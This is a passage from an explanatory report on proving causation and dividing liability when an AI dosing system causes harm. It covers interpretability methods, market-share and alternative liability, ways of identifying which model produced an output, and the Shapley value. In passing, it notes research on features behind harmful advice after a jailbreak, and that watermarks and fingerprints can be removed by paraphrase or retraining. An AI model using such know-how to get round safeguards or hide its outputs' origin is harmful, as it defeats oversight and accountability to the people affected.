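The indirect effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. In tests on 1,000 facts with GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward parts of the layers, which process each word separately, had a much larger effect there than attention, which moves information between words.

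Researchers still use the three runs. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the result as the percentage of the lost probability that is recovered. By that measure, the recovery at layer 15 would be about 47 per cent. But the noise can affect the result. Meng and colleagues found similar patterns with different kinds of noise, whereas *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023) found the method highly sensitive to the type and amount. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeated the original analysis and found a less stable pattern.

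An expert can avoid noise by copying activations between runs on two real prompts, which is called activation patching. Suppose the dosing model gives the correct unit a probability of 0.98 on a reworded version of the order and 0.10 on the order from the incident. The expert copies one layer's activations from the first run into the second, and the probability rises to 0.54. Copying the layer's activations recovered half of the difference (0.44 out of 0.88), but that fraction is not a probability of causation or a share of responsibility.

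### Attribution graphs

Causal tracing shows where information matters but not what the information is. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, presents a way to map the steps between a prompt and the output. The researchers train a more readable "replacement model" to imitate the feed-forward parts of the original. It consists of features, which are units that are rarely active and often correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt, with arrows showing how strongly the words and features promote or suppress later features and the output.

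In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". They then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". They needed this test because a graph describes the replacement model and is only a hypothesis about the original.

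The researchers got "satisfying insight" from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. On a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best replacement model produced the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. The researchers add corrections so that the two models match exactly on the prompt under study, but the replacement may still reach the answer differently.

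The figure of a quarter dates from March 2025, and the method has developed since then:

- **Attention.** The first graphs did not explain why a model attends to one word and not another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this. It could matter for the unit error if the dosing model ignored the word "micrograms".
- **Access.** Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) let outsiders draw graphs for popular models with public weights. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.
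- **Interpretation.** People used to work out by hand what each feature meant. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated this, and in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct they found groups of features responsible for harmful advice after a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards).
- **Detecting errors.** *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) found that when models answer from retrieved documents, correct answers tend to have deeper and better-connected graphs than unfaithful ones. That is a general tendency, so a fragmented graph would be a warning sign and not proof of what caused a particular error.

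Anthropic has also tried the graphs as a practical tool in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Meng and colleagues supported their results by editing the model in the region that tracing had identified, which changed the facts as intended. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether edits work better at the locations tracing identifies. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and tried to overwrite each one at different layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, the standard place for these edits, they were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect.

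Hase and colleagues still think tracing shows where a model carries a fact, but they distinguish this from where best to change it, because an edit in one layer can override information from another. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Even when they designed an editing task to resemble tracing, the tracing results explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation in editing success. A feature's connections to later parts of the model may be a better guide to where a change will work. In a preliminary note in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report that these connections predict whether changing the feature will change behaviour.

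In litigation, a successful repair can be mistaken for proof of where the fault was. If the fine-tuner's expert corrects the unit error by editing a layer that fine-tuning did not change, that does not show that the base model was at fault.

### When other components compensate

Researchers can also disable part of a model and see whether the answer changes, a method called ablation. This resembles a but-for test, but the rest of the model can compensate for the disabled part. McGrath and colleagues ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. When they disabled one attention layer, a later one sometimes contributed more. Some feed-forward layers that had been reducing support for the answer also reduced it by less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost support. Disabling a layer that contributes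 10 units of support might therefore reduce the total by only 3, making an important layer look minor.

Rushing and Nanda (2024) found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that several families of models compensate when a component is disabled. The amount of compensation varied greatly from prompt to prompt and sometimes exceeded the effect that was lost.

The resemblance to overdetermination in law is close. Two components that are each enough to produce an answer behave like the old table and the unit error:

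| How the two components combine | Disable one | Damage both, then restore one |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Answer survives | Answer returns |
| Both are necessary | Answer disappears | Answer does not return |

Ablation misses both components in the first row, as the but-for test would. Restoration finds them but misses the components in the second row, so an expert who has used only one of the two methods can't rule a component out.

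A backup that acts only when another component fails is closer to preemption. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the one that acted or the one that would have compensated, and suggest that Halpern's work on actual causality may help. Applying his approach here means disabling the first component while holding the others at their actual values. McGrath and colleagues already calculate a very similar quantity, the direct effect, which is 10 units in the example above, not 3. If the answer depended on those 10 units, the layer was a cause.

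More recent work suggests that some of these components are not backups. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four models from different families on true-or-false questions. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers weakened the signal from those neurons in steps instead of disabling them. A backup should do nothing until the signal becomes weak enough, then switch on. But 68 of the 81 later components they examined responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those 68 pushed against it. As the signal weakened, those 52 pushed back less, which can look like a backup switching on.

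If this holds beyond one simple task, preemption is the wrong comparison for such components, though ablation would still understate their causal role. Ahmad and colleagues also show that common ways of disabling a component, such as setting it to zero, remove a different amount of the signal on each prompt, so two experts could disable the same component and get different results.

Overdetermination should be less of a problem for the patient when it occurs inside a model than when it occurs between suppliers. Careless fine-tuning can create several routes to the same error, but one company is responsible for all of them, and retraining on sound orders would remove them together. The difficulty returns if the base model already had its own route to the unit error, because each company's work may then have been enough to cause it.

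### Several explanations for one answer

Different explanations of an output can pass the same test about equally well. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compares three methods of scoring how much each input matters to neural networks that plan vehicle routes. With all three methods, altering the highest-scoring input changed the network's decision about half the time. But the methods disagreed about which kind of information the network relied on most.

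Language models often have more than one route to an answer. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel mechanisms in almost every prompt they studied. In the Dallas example, a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" operated alongside the route through Texas, so two experts could each present a real mechanism and leave out the other's. The mechanism an expert finds may also depend on the choice of replacement model. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* broadly supports the method but hints that different replacement models may divide up the same mechanism differently.

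The strength of an arrow in the graph can also mislead. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model whose training had given it odd preferences, including one for chocolate in recipes. The model recommended adding chocolate to soup. The graph attributed this mainly to general cooking features and only weakly to features representing the odd preferences, yet suppressing the preference features changed the answer to "vegetables". An expert who relied on the graph alone might have dismissed those features. However, researchers in such experiments often push features below zero, which is a bigger change than removing them.

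An expert can test competing explanations where their predictions differ. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes two conditions for a faithful explanation. The explanation must predict, within a stated tolerance, the effects of a defined set of changes to the model, and training must have prepared the model for the altered states those changes produce. Most existing models are unlikely to meet the second condition, but an expert can check the first on any model whose weights are available. If two explanations predict the same result for every change that matters to the case, the court does not need to choose between them.

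### Which legal questions need a trace?

The patient can use replay and retraining to test whether the dosing model's output caused the injury, without looking inside the model. A 2026 evaluation by Anthropic supports relying on such tests. AI agents had to predict whether a particular change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour, and the researchers then checked the predictions by making the change. Agents with interpretability tools predicted no better than agents without them, and anyone who can run the changed prompt can see the result without needing a prediction.

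Internal tracing is more relevant to why the model erred. Under the EU's product liability directive, a high error rate on ordinary orders could help show that the dosing model lacked the safety people may expect, whatever the mechanism. In many American states, a claimant who alleges a design defect must also show that a reasonable alternative design was available. One candidate is a program that converts every dosing table to milligrams before the table is given to the model. But if a trace showed that the model's choice of unit depended on the drug's name and not on the table, converting the table would not have helped. The safer design would then be an ordinary program that does the whole calculation. An expert could test either design without tracing the model, but a trace would help the expert choose which to propose.

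Tracing may be most useful where the law forbids making a decision for a particular reason. Suppose the hospital also used a model to rank patients for intensive care, and one of them alleged direct discrimination under England's Equality Act 2010. The claim would depend on whether the patient was treated that way because of a protected characteristic such as race. An expert could change the ethnicity in the patient's record and run the model again, but this test could miss the effect of ethnicity if the model had inferred it from a name or postcode.

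Lindsey and colleagues showed that a trace can reveal an inference that appears nowhere in the prompt. They described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and other symptoms to Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked which other symptom to check for. The model activated features for pre-eclampsia, which was not mentioned in the prompt, and suggested visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a different diagnosis. Finding no features for ethnicity in a trace would prove much less because, as the researchers warn, their method could easily miss something important.

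### The unit error

An expert with the weights of both the base model and the fine-tuned model could trace the order through each. The results might show that the fine-tuned model never used the word "micrograms", or that it represented the unit correctly at first and lost it in a later layer. They might also show a route to "milligrams" that the base model lacks. Each of these would help to explain the error, but lawyers could easily draw too much from them:

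| Finding | Conclusion it does not support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The error uses features that the base model already had | The base-model developer caused it | Fine-tuning may have connected harmless features in a harmful way |
| The error uses a route that fine-tuning created | The 200 faulty orders caused it | The 3,800 sound orders also changed the model |
| Disabling that route removes the error | Careful training would have prevented it | A careful fine-tuner would have trained a different model, which might have found another route to the error |
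| The trace finds no such route | The fine-tuner did not cause it | The method often fails to find the mechanism |

The first row reflects an observation by Lindsey and colleagues that Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to have formed a general feature for harmful requests during fine-tuning by combining more specific concepts from its earlier training. Most of what a fine-tuned model does will involve features from earlier training, so their presence is very weak evidence of who was at fault.

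For the claim against the fine-tuner, retraining remains the better evidence because it changes what the company did wrong. A trace could still help because it concerns how this model processed this order, unlike the evidence of general risk that failed in *Holmes*. It would strengthen the inference that the faulty orders contributed to this error if it showed a route to "milligrams" that also appeared in models trained on the faulty orders but not in models trained on sound ones.

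### Closed models and the text between them

Tracing requires the model's weights. The fine-tuner has them if it adapted an open model on its own computers, but if it used the base-model developer's hosted service, the developer may be the only party that has them. The patient's expert might then want to study a similar open model instead.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such substitutes work, using eleven models from four families. It compared the models' answers to a set of yes-or-no reading questions and the effects of removing one sentence at a time from the prompts. For a typical pair of one open and one closed model, the open model's answers explained 67 per cent of the variation in the closed model's answers, but the effects of removing sentences from the open model's prompts explained only 40 per cent of the variation in those effects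 on the closed model. Models that gave the same answer often relied on different parts of the prompt. The gap between the two figures narrowed, and even reversed, on questions that both models answered correctly. Attention patterns were very similar across the open models, but in a typical pair they explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how removing sentences affected the closed model. An open substitute that made the same unit error would therefore be weak evidence of why the dosing model made it.

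Access to one model's weights is not enough to trace a cause through a system of several models. An attribution graph explains one token of one model's output, starting from the text in that model's prompt. A graph of the dosing model could start from the old table, but it could not show why the retrieval agent sent that table. If both components run on closed models, the expert cannot trace either one. Even with both sets of weights, the expert would have to trace each model separately, because they exchange only text, and then connect the results by changing that text and rerunning the second model.

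## What if nobody can tell which model produced the harmful output?

Replay, retraining and tracing all require the expert to know which model to test. The dosing case involved only one dosing model, but some systems choose among several for each request, to save money or handle busy periods. Suppose the hospital's orchestrator divides its orders among three dosing models from different companies and keeps no record of which model handled which order. This time the table is current, and the overdose happened because one model misread the units and the checking agent raised no alert.

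| Company | Share of the hospital's orders | Orders misread per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 |
| B | 30% | 4 |
| C | 20% | 2 |

Under ordinary legal principles, a patient who sues the three companies must prove which one caused the £900,000 loss, even if all three trained their models carelessly.

### Alternative liability

American courts have a rule for this problem, best known from the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two men hunting quail with Charles Summers both fired at a bird in his direction from 75 yards away. A pellet hit him in the eye, and nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The court held that both men had been negligent towards Summers, so each had to prove that he had not caused the injury. Otherwise, both might escape liability by blaming each other. If neither could prove it, each was liable for the whole loss.

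The court drew on *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), in which a patient was injured while unconscious during surgery. The patient did not have to identify who was responsible, and the doctors and nurse had to explain what they had done. A sedated patient is in a similar position to an unconscious one.

The rule fits the three dosing models quite well, because the patient can sue every company that might be responsible. The companies' best reply is that both hunters fired towards Summers, whereas only one model handled this patient's order. But the hunter who missed did Summers no harm either. Each company exposed the patient to a risk by supplying a carelessly built model that the orchestrator might have chosen for any order.

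Courts disagree about whether the defendants must also know more than the claimant about what happened. California courts do not require this, while New York's highest court has described it as a general requirement. The companies would usually meet it, since they run the servers.

### Market-share liability

Alternative liability works badly when there are too many possible wrongdoers to sue. This was the problem with DES, a synthetic hormone that American doctors prescribed from the 1940s to 1971 to prevent miscarriage. It caused cancer and other conditions in some of the daughters of women who took it, often many years later. By then, few of the daughters could find out who had made their mothers' pills.

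In the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), about 200 companies had made the drug DES, but only five were before the court. Perhaps none of the five had made the pills that Judith Sindell's mother took. The majority held that Sindell could still proceed if she sued the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES that her mother might have taken. Each defendant would pay a part of her damages equal to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it made no DES until after Sindell was born.

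This is market-share liability, and its justification depends on there being many cases. A company that sold 20 per cent of the pills presumably caused about 20 per cent of the injuries. If it pays 20 per cent of every claimant's loss, it pays about the same total as it would by fully compensating only the people it injured. Three of the seven judges dissented, objecting that a company might have to pay a claimant it had very probably never harmed.

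In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989), the New York Court of Appeals went further. A company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy had to pay its share even if it could prove that someone else made the claimant's pills. The majority thought a company would get a windfall if it escaped liability because its pills had a recognisable shape or because it had supplied only certain pharmacies. It based liability on the risk each company had created for the public, and accepted that this separated liability from causation in the individual case. One judge would have let companies escape liability by proving they hadn't made the claimant's pills, but would have made each of the others liable for the whole loss.

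The courts also had to decide who bears the shares of companies that have closed or that the claimant has not sued. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the Supreme Court of California put this loss on the claimant. It refused to increase the other companies' payments because they would then be paying for injuries their products had not caused.

| State | Can a company clear itself by proving it did not make the pills? | Who bears the missing shares? |
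|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Claimant |
| New York | No, if it sold DES for use in pregnancy | Claimant |
| Washington | Yes | Companies that cannot prove their own shares, or the claimant in some cases |

If company C had gone out of business, the patient would recover 80 per cent of the loss, or £720,000, under the California and New York rules. Under alternative liability, the patient could recover all £900,000 from company A or company B.

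Many states never accepted market-share liability. As Page (2019) recounts in *Write This Down*, Missouri's highest court thought the doctrine abandoned the requirement of causation and might discourage drug research. Iowa's highest court thought such a change should be left to the legislature, and the Illinois court feared it would bog down the judiciary. Ohio and Georgia have banned market-share claims by statute.

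English courts have not adopted market-share liability either. The House of Lords cited *Hymowitz v Eli Lilly and Co* in *Barker v Corus*, the asbestos case in which it made each employer pay only for its share of the risk. But *Barker* falls under the narrow exception for material increase in risk, which probably would not apply here because a simple log could have identified the model.

### European alternatives

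In the Netherlands, DES producers were jointly and severally liable, as Hondius (1994) reports in *A Dutch DES-case*. A claimant could therefore recover the whole loss from any one of them, and the producers bore the risk that some of them could not pay.

Two model codes written by scholars address this problem, though neither is binding law. Under Article 3:103 of the Principles of European Tort Law, if several activities could each have caused the damage alone and nobody knows which one did, each counts as a cause in proportion to the likelihood that it caused the damage. The Draft Common Frame of Reference instead presumes that each possible wrongdoer caused the damage unless that party proves otherwise.

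The choice matters most when a company that is likely to be responsible cannot pay. The calculation below puts the likelihood that company B's model produced the misread order at about 57 per cent. If company B were insolvent, the patient would recover only about £386,000 under Article 3:103, but could recover the full £900,000 from company A or company C under the Dutch approach.

### Are AI models interchangeable?

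Page reduces the American conditions for market-share liability to two. Several manufacturers must have made an identical product, and the claimant must be unable to identify which of them made the unit that caused the harm. Some courts have added other conditions. California requires the defendants to account for a substantial share of the market, and the claimant must not be to blame for being unable to identify the manufacturer. New York stressed the long delay before injuries from the drug DES appeared.

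The patient meets the condition about blame because the hospital, not the patient, failed to keep a record. The hospital might not meet it if it compensates the patient and then sues the three companies, because they can reply that the hospital created the problem by not logging which model it used.

The requirement that the products be identical is a much bigger obstacle. All DES had the same chemical formula, whereas the three dosing models misread units at different rates. Even one company's model can have different error rates depending on its version, prompt wording and safeguards, so two hospitals that use the same model could face quite different risks.

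American courts have refused to apply market-share liability to products that vary less than AI models do. They rejected it for lead paint because manufacturers used different amounts of lead pigment, and for breast implants because designs and warnings differed. They rejected it for cigarettes partly because smokers should know which brands they smoked.

The most helpful precedent for the patient is *Smith v. Cutter Biological* (1991), in which Hawaii's highest court allowed a man who had contracted HIV from a blood product to bring a market-share claim against its four suppliers. The product's danger varied with the donor, but the man made a similar complaint against every supplier, that it had failed to screen donors and to warn patients. A patient could likewise argue that all three AI companies had failed to check their training data for unit errors. Page knows of no other court that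 has relaxed the requirement of uniform danger in this way.

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that market-share liability suits AI because a few large companies dominate the industry, their algorithms are similar, and some harms may not appear for years. According to Lior, scholars have either rejected this approach or not explored it enough. Lior adds that the threat of such liability would encourage companies to document and track their products.

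The last argument is the strongest, because a company that can trace its outputs can often show that it did not cause the harm. (New York's DES rule would give it less reason to do so, since that proof would not release it from liability.) The argument from similarity is weaker, because injuries come from models' mistakes, and models with the same architecture can make different ones. The argument from concentration is also weaker than it seems. When only a few companies could be responsible, a claimant can often sue them all and rely on alternative liability, which offers full compensation.

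Lior also defends the doctrine on moral grounds, arguing that companies in an industry learn from each other's products and follow the same safety standards. The Supreme Court of California rejected a similar argument in *Sindell*. It said companies commonly rely on each other's experience, and that treating this as joint wrongdoing could make almost any manufacturer liable for its whole industry's defective products.

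### Shares of use or shares of error

If a court did apply the doctrine to the three models, it would have to decide what to measure. Out of a million orders, the hospital would send 500,000 to company A, whose model would misread 50 of them. The full calculation is:

| Company | Misread orders per million | Share of orders | Share of misread orders | Payment by share of orders | Payment by share of misread orders |
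|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50% | 24% | £450,000 | £214,000 |
| B | 120 | 30% | 57% | £270,000 | £514,000 |
| C | 40 | 20% | 19% | £180,000 | £171,000 |

The doctrine's rationale supports dividing losses by each company's share of misread orders rather than its share of all orders. California's courts wanted each company's payments to match the injuries its own products caused. If all 210 misread orders led to equal injuries, dividing the losses by share of all orders would charge company A for 105 injuries when its model caused 50, and company B for 63 when its model caused 120. New York's rationale, which ties liability to the risk each company created, also supports using misread orders, because company B created the most risk. The DES courts could use sales figures only because every pill of the same kind carried the same danger.

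Sales figures are easier to prove, however. Invoices would show each company's share of sales to the hospital almost exactly, while the parties could argue for years about error rates. An average error rate may also be the wrong one to use. If company B's model is poor at children's antibiotics but excellent at adult sedatives, its average is a poor estimate of its error rate on this patient's order. If the three models misread 3, 0.5 and 2 in 10,000 adult sedative orders, the companies' shares of the expected errors become 73, 7 and 20 per cent, and company A's model is the most likely source of the error.

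Courts similarly disagreed about the market's geographic scope. Some defined the DES market as narrowly as the evidence allowed, down to a single pharmacy, while New York used national figures. Page, who prefers a national market, gives an example of two companies and two pharmacies. The first company supplies 90 per cent of one pharmacy's DES and 10 per cent of the other's, but the second pharmacy's records have burned. If the court presumes equal shares there, and each pharmacy gives rise to one claim of equal size, the first company pays 70 per cent of the damages although it supplied only half of the drug. The same distortion could arise if some hospitals kept routing records and others did not.

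Because 57 per cent is above the balance of probabilities, the patient might instead sue company B alone and claim the whole £900,000. But a judge might be reluctant to decide the case on statistics alone, without evidence about this particular order. If every victim succeeded this way, company B would pay for all 210 injuries, including 90 that its model did not cause, while the other two careless companies would pay nothing.

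### Identifying the model

These rules are unnecessary if someone can identify the model, and the best evidence for that is usually a log. Even if the orchestrator kept no routing record, each company that hosts its own model may have recorded the requests it received, if only for billing. The patient's order should appear in one company's log. The other two can clear themselves and identify the third by showing that their logs are complete and do not contain the order.

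Logs may fail to identify the model for several reasons. A company may have deleted its log, or the log may show only a model name that several versions share. The orchestrator may also have sent the order to a second model when the first was slow, so it appears in two logs. Matching by time alone is unreliable on a busy system. If the hospital sends ten orders a minute and the clocks may differ by a minute either way, about 20 orders could match, though the patient's weight and the drug would narrow them down.

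#### Watermarks

Developers can watermark a model's output with a secret word list. In a simple version, the list changes from word to word and always covers half the vocabulary, so ordinary text matches it about half the time. The probability that at least 130 of 200 words would match by chance is about 1 in 75,000.

A dosing order is far too short for a watermark test. Even if all ten of its words matched, the probability of a coincidence would be about 1 in 1,000, and the model couldn't freely choose most of those words. It must write the drug's name and a unit, and a watermark strong enough to change the dose would be dangerous. If only three words could have varied, the probability of all three matching by coincidence would be 1 in 8. Watermarks work better on long reports or letters, unless someone has paraphrased or translated them. The test also requires the developer to have added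 a watermark and someone with the secret key to run it.

#### Fingerprints

Fingerprinting relies on features that distinguish one model from another. For example, a developer can train its model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. Asking that question can reveal which model a service uses today, but not which model wrote a particular order last month. Further training or a filter on the answers can also remove or hide the fingerprint.

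Another kind uses a program that recognises a model's style. Suppose the program names the right model 90 per cent of the time and each wrong one 5 per cent of the time, and it attributes the misread order to company A. Because company A's model makes relatively few of the errors, the probability that it made this error is about 85 per cent, not 90. Style is most useful in long, free text. If all three models write "5,000 mg" in the same format, the program cannot tell them apart.

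For short outputs, the error itself may be the best evidence of which model produced it. An expert could give the order from the incident to each model 1,000 times. Suppose company A's model misreads it once, company B's 200 times and company C's five times. Given how often the hospital used each model, the probability that company B's model produced the error is about 98 per cent. This test provides much better evidence than the general error rates because it uses the actual order. Like any replay, it needs the original models and the exact prompt. The method also fails if the orchestrator chose models according to the type of order and the expert does not allow for that.

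#### Tests of derivation

Other tests examine whether one model derives from another. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so an expert with both models' weights can look for a similarity that independent training would not produce. To estimate the error rate, the expert can also compare the suspected parent with 99 unrelated models of the same design. If the suspected descendant is more similar to the parent than any of the 99, the chance that an unrelated model would have ranked first in its place is 1 in 100, assuming it was equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

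Heavy retraining weakens this evidence. Distillation can eliminate it, because a student model may learn the teacher's behaviour without copying its parameters. When the weights are secret, the expert can compare only outputs, and two models may make the same mistakes because they were trained on similar data. A positive result shows that two products derived from the same parent have something in common, but it does not distinguish between them.

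### One base model behind several products

That common origin may matter more than which product was involved. If companies A, B and C all adapted the same base model and the unit error came from it, the base model's developer is known even if the product that handled the order is not. Similarly, if every paint maker had bought its lead pigment from the same manufacturer, that manufacturer would be known no matter whose paint was used.

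The patient must still prove that the base model carried the defect. The clearest evidence would be that the base model and all three products misread the order from the incident nearly every time, while a carefully trained base model, with the same later fine-tuning, would have led to products that read it correctly. General error rates are less conclusive. Suppose the base model misreads 1 order in 10,000, and fine-tuning sometimes added errors but never corrected any:

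| Source of the error | Misread orders per million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, through any of the three products | 100 | 47.6% |
| Company A's fine-tuning | 0 | 0% |
| Company B's fine-tuning | 90 | 42.9% |
| Company C's fine-tuning | 20 | 9.5% |

Company B's model probably produced the harmful order, but company B's fine-tuning probably did not cause the error. No source reaches 50 per cent, so a court that relied only on these figures could not find on the balance of probabilities that any one source caused the injury. The figures also weaken the claim against company A under alternative liability, because its fine-tuning added no errors. The patient would have to show that company A should have detected and corrected the error it inherited.

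Even when the defect clearly came from the base model, its developer could resist the claim on the grounds described earlier. In England, the developer could argue that dosing was an insufficiently tested use of a general-purpose model. In the EU, it could argue that the base model did not make the whole dosing product defective.

Companies sometimes sell access to another developer's model without changing it. If the three products were the same version of one model with the same settings, they would be as interchangeable as DES pills, and shares of orders would be a fair measure of risk. But the patient would then know who made the model. The patient would need market-share liability only to sue the sellers, perhaps for failing to warn the hospital about unit errors.

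## How can damages be divided among several contributors?

In the original dosing case, everyone knows which components failed. If a court holds all three suppliers liable, it must still decide how much of the £900,000 the patient can collect from each company and how the companies divide the cost among themselves. These amounts can differ, because one supplier may have to pay the patient everything and then recover most of it from the others.

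### What the patient can collect

Under joint and several liability, the patient can recover the whole loss from any one of the liable companies. England usually applies this rule when an injury cannot be divided among those who caused it. Under several liability, which American lawyers also call proportionate liability, each company owes the patient only its own share. Nevada and Oregon generally apply several liability in negligence cases. Some other states compromise, for example by making a defendant liable for the whole loss only if it bears at least 51 per cent of the fault.

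The choice matters most when a company can't pay. Suppose the checking agent's supplier is responsible for half the loss and is insolvent, while the other two companies are responsible for a quarter each. Under several liability, the patient recovers only £450,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient recovers the full £900,000, and the solvent companies have to cover the insolvent supplier's half, usually in proportion to their own shares. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an Arizona case in which solvent defendants with shares of 10 and 40 per cent ended up bearing 20 and 80 per cent.

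Courts treat divisible injuries differently. If a court can tell which part of the harm a defendant caused, it has little reason to hold that defendant liable for the rest. The patient's brain injury can't be divided this way, and each supplier's breach was a cause of all of it. Limiting the patient's claim against each supplier would therefore protect a wrongdoer at the victim's expense.

Real cases can mix the two. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) discusses the English Court of Appeal's decision in *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001). Mrs Webb, whose leg was vulnerable from childhood polio, fell on the forecourt of the bank, her employer. A hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank paid her £165,953 for both the fall and the amputation, then brought a contribution claim, which asks others liable for the same damage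 to pay their share. The court attributed £53,945 to the fall, and the bank bore that alone. The bank and the hospital trust were both liable for the remaining £112,008, for the amputation, and the court charged 75 per cent of it to the trust. In total, the bank paid £81,947 and the trust paid £84,006.

The injured person may also have been careless. Under comparative fault, a claimant who is 1 per cent to blame for a $100,000 injury recovers $99,000. A few American states still apply contributory negligence, under which the same claimant recovers nothing. Other states bar the claim only when the claimant's share of the blame reaches 50 or 51 per cent. English courts reduce the damages by whatever they consider just and equitable. The patient in the dosing case did nothing wrong, so no reduction applies.

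### Causation and blame

When one liable party claims contribution from another in England, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 requires the court to order an amount that is "just and equitable" given each party's responsibility for the damage. The court can excuse a party entirely or order it to reimburse the whole sum. A hospital that had to compensate the patient but was not careless itself could ask the suppliers for full reimbursement.

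A party's responsibility depends on both how strongly its conduct contributed to the damage and how much it was to blame. In *Tomkins v Royal Mail Group plc* (2005), which concerned a claimant's own carelessness, the High Court in England first assessed causal contributions. It then decided what was just and equitable, and at that stage it could consider how far the defendants had fallen below reasonable standards. Litigation Letter's *Assessing contribution* reports a Court of Appeal decision that facts with no causal effect should have only a limited role under the 1978 Act.

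The American Third Restatement has a similar procedure. The court divides the damages by causation as far as it can, then assigns percentages of responsibility for each part that it cannot divide further. In 2026, Colorado adopted a narrower rule for AI, under which courts allocate fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination claims about automated decisions.

In the dosing case, the retrieval agent's supplier had known about the new table for three weeks, while the fine-tuner may never have suspected that its sample orders were faulty. A judge could reasonably make the supplier pay more than the fine-tuner, even though either error alone would have emptied the syringe. Judges are used to comparing blame, but it is less obvious what it means for one cause to be stronger than another when the injury is all or nothing.

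### The Shapley value

Some economists would measure causal strength with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the gains or costs of a joint activity. Imagine the three breaches happening one at a time, in every possible order, and charge the whole loss to whichever breach completes the injury:

| Imagined order of the breaches | Breach that completes the injury |
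|---|---|
| Table, units, check | Check |
| Units, table, check | Check |
| Table, check, units | Check |
| Units, check, table | Check |
| Check, table, units | Table |
| Check, units, table | Units |

The failed check completes the injury in four of the six orders, so its supplier pays 2/3 of the loss, or £600,000. The other two pay 1/6 each, or £150,000. (The orders are imaginary and have nothing to do with when the errors really occurred.)

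For larger cases there is a formula. Let v(S) be the loss that a set S of breaches would have caused without the others, and let n be the total number of breaches. The share of breach i is the sum, over every set S that does not contain i, of

|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

*Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) works through a case with the same structure. Three firms discharge 50, 30 and 30 units of chemicals into a salmon pond, and anything above 75 units kills the fish. The fish die only if the first firm and at least one of the others discharge, so the shares are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The article notes that the but-for test compares only the full set of breaches with the set missing one of them. The Shapley value uses every combination, which brings it close to the NESS test.

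The main argument for the Shapley value is that no other rule has all four of these properties:

- The shares add up to the whole loss.
- A party whose conduct makes no difference in any combination pays nothing.
- Parties with identical effects pay the same.
- If the same parties cause two separate losses, each pays the same total whether the court divides the losses together or one at a time.

The first three are easy to accept in law. Ferey and Dehez connect the fourth with the Restatement's practice of treating separate parts of the harm separately. *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) uses a similar argument to divide compensation among price-fixing companies.

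### Three ways to divide £900,000

The Shapley value is not the only candidate. A court could scale the degrees of responsibility from earlier (1, 1/2 and 1/2) so that they add up to 1, or simply divide the loss equally:

| Rule | Checking agent | Retrieval agent | Dosing model | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | £600,000 | £150,000 | £150,000 | A breach matters more if it completes the injury in more orders |
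| Scaled degrees of responsibility | £450,000 | £225,000 | £225,000 | A breach matters less if other errors need correcting before it makes a difference |
| Equal shares | £300,000 | £300,000 | £300,000 | Every liable party is equally responsible |

If the old table and the failed check were the only faults, both would be necessary for the injury, and each supplier would pay £450,000 under all three rules. If the unit error is then added, without making the injury any worse, the checking agent's supplier pays £150,000 more under the Shapley value, the same under the scaled degrees, and £150,000 less under equal shares. The mathematics does not settle whether that supplier should pay more. One could argue that a check matters more when it has more errors to catch, but also that the supplier did the same thing wrong in both cases and should not pay extra because another company was careless.

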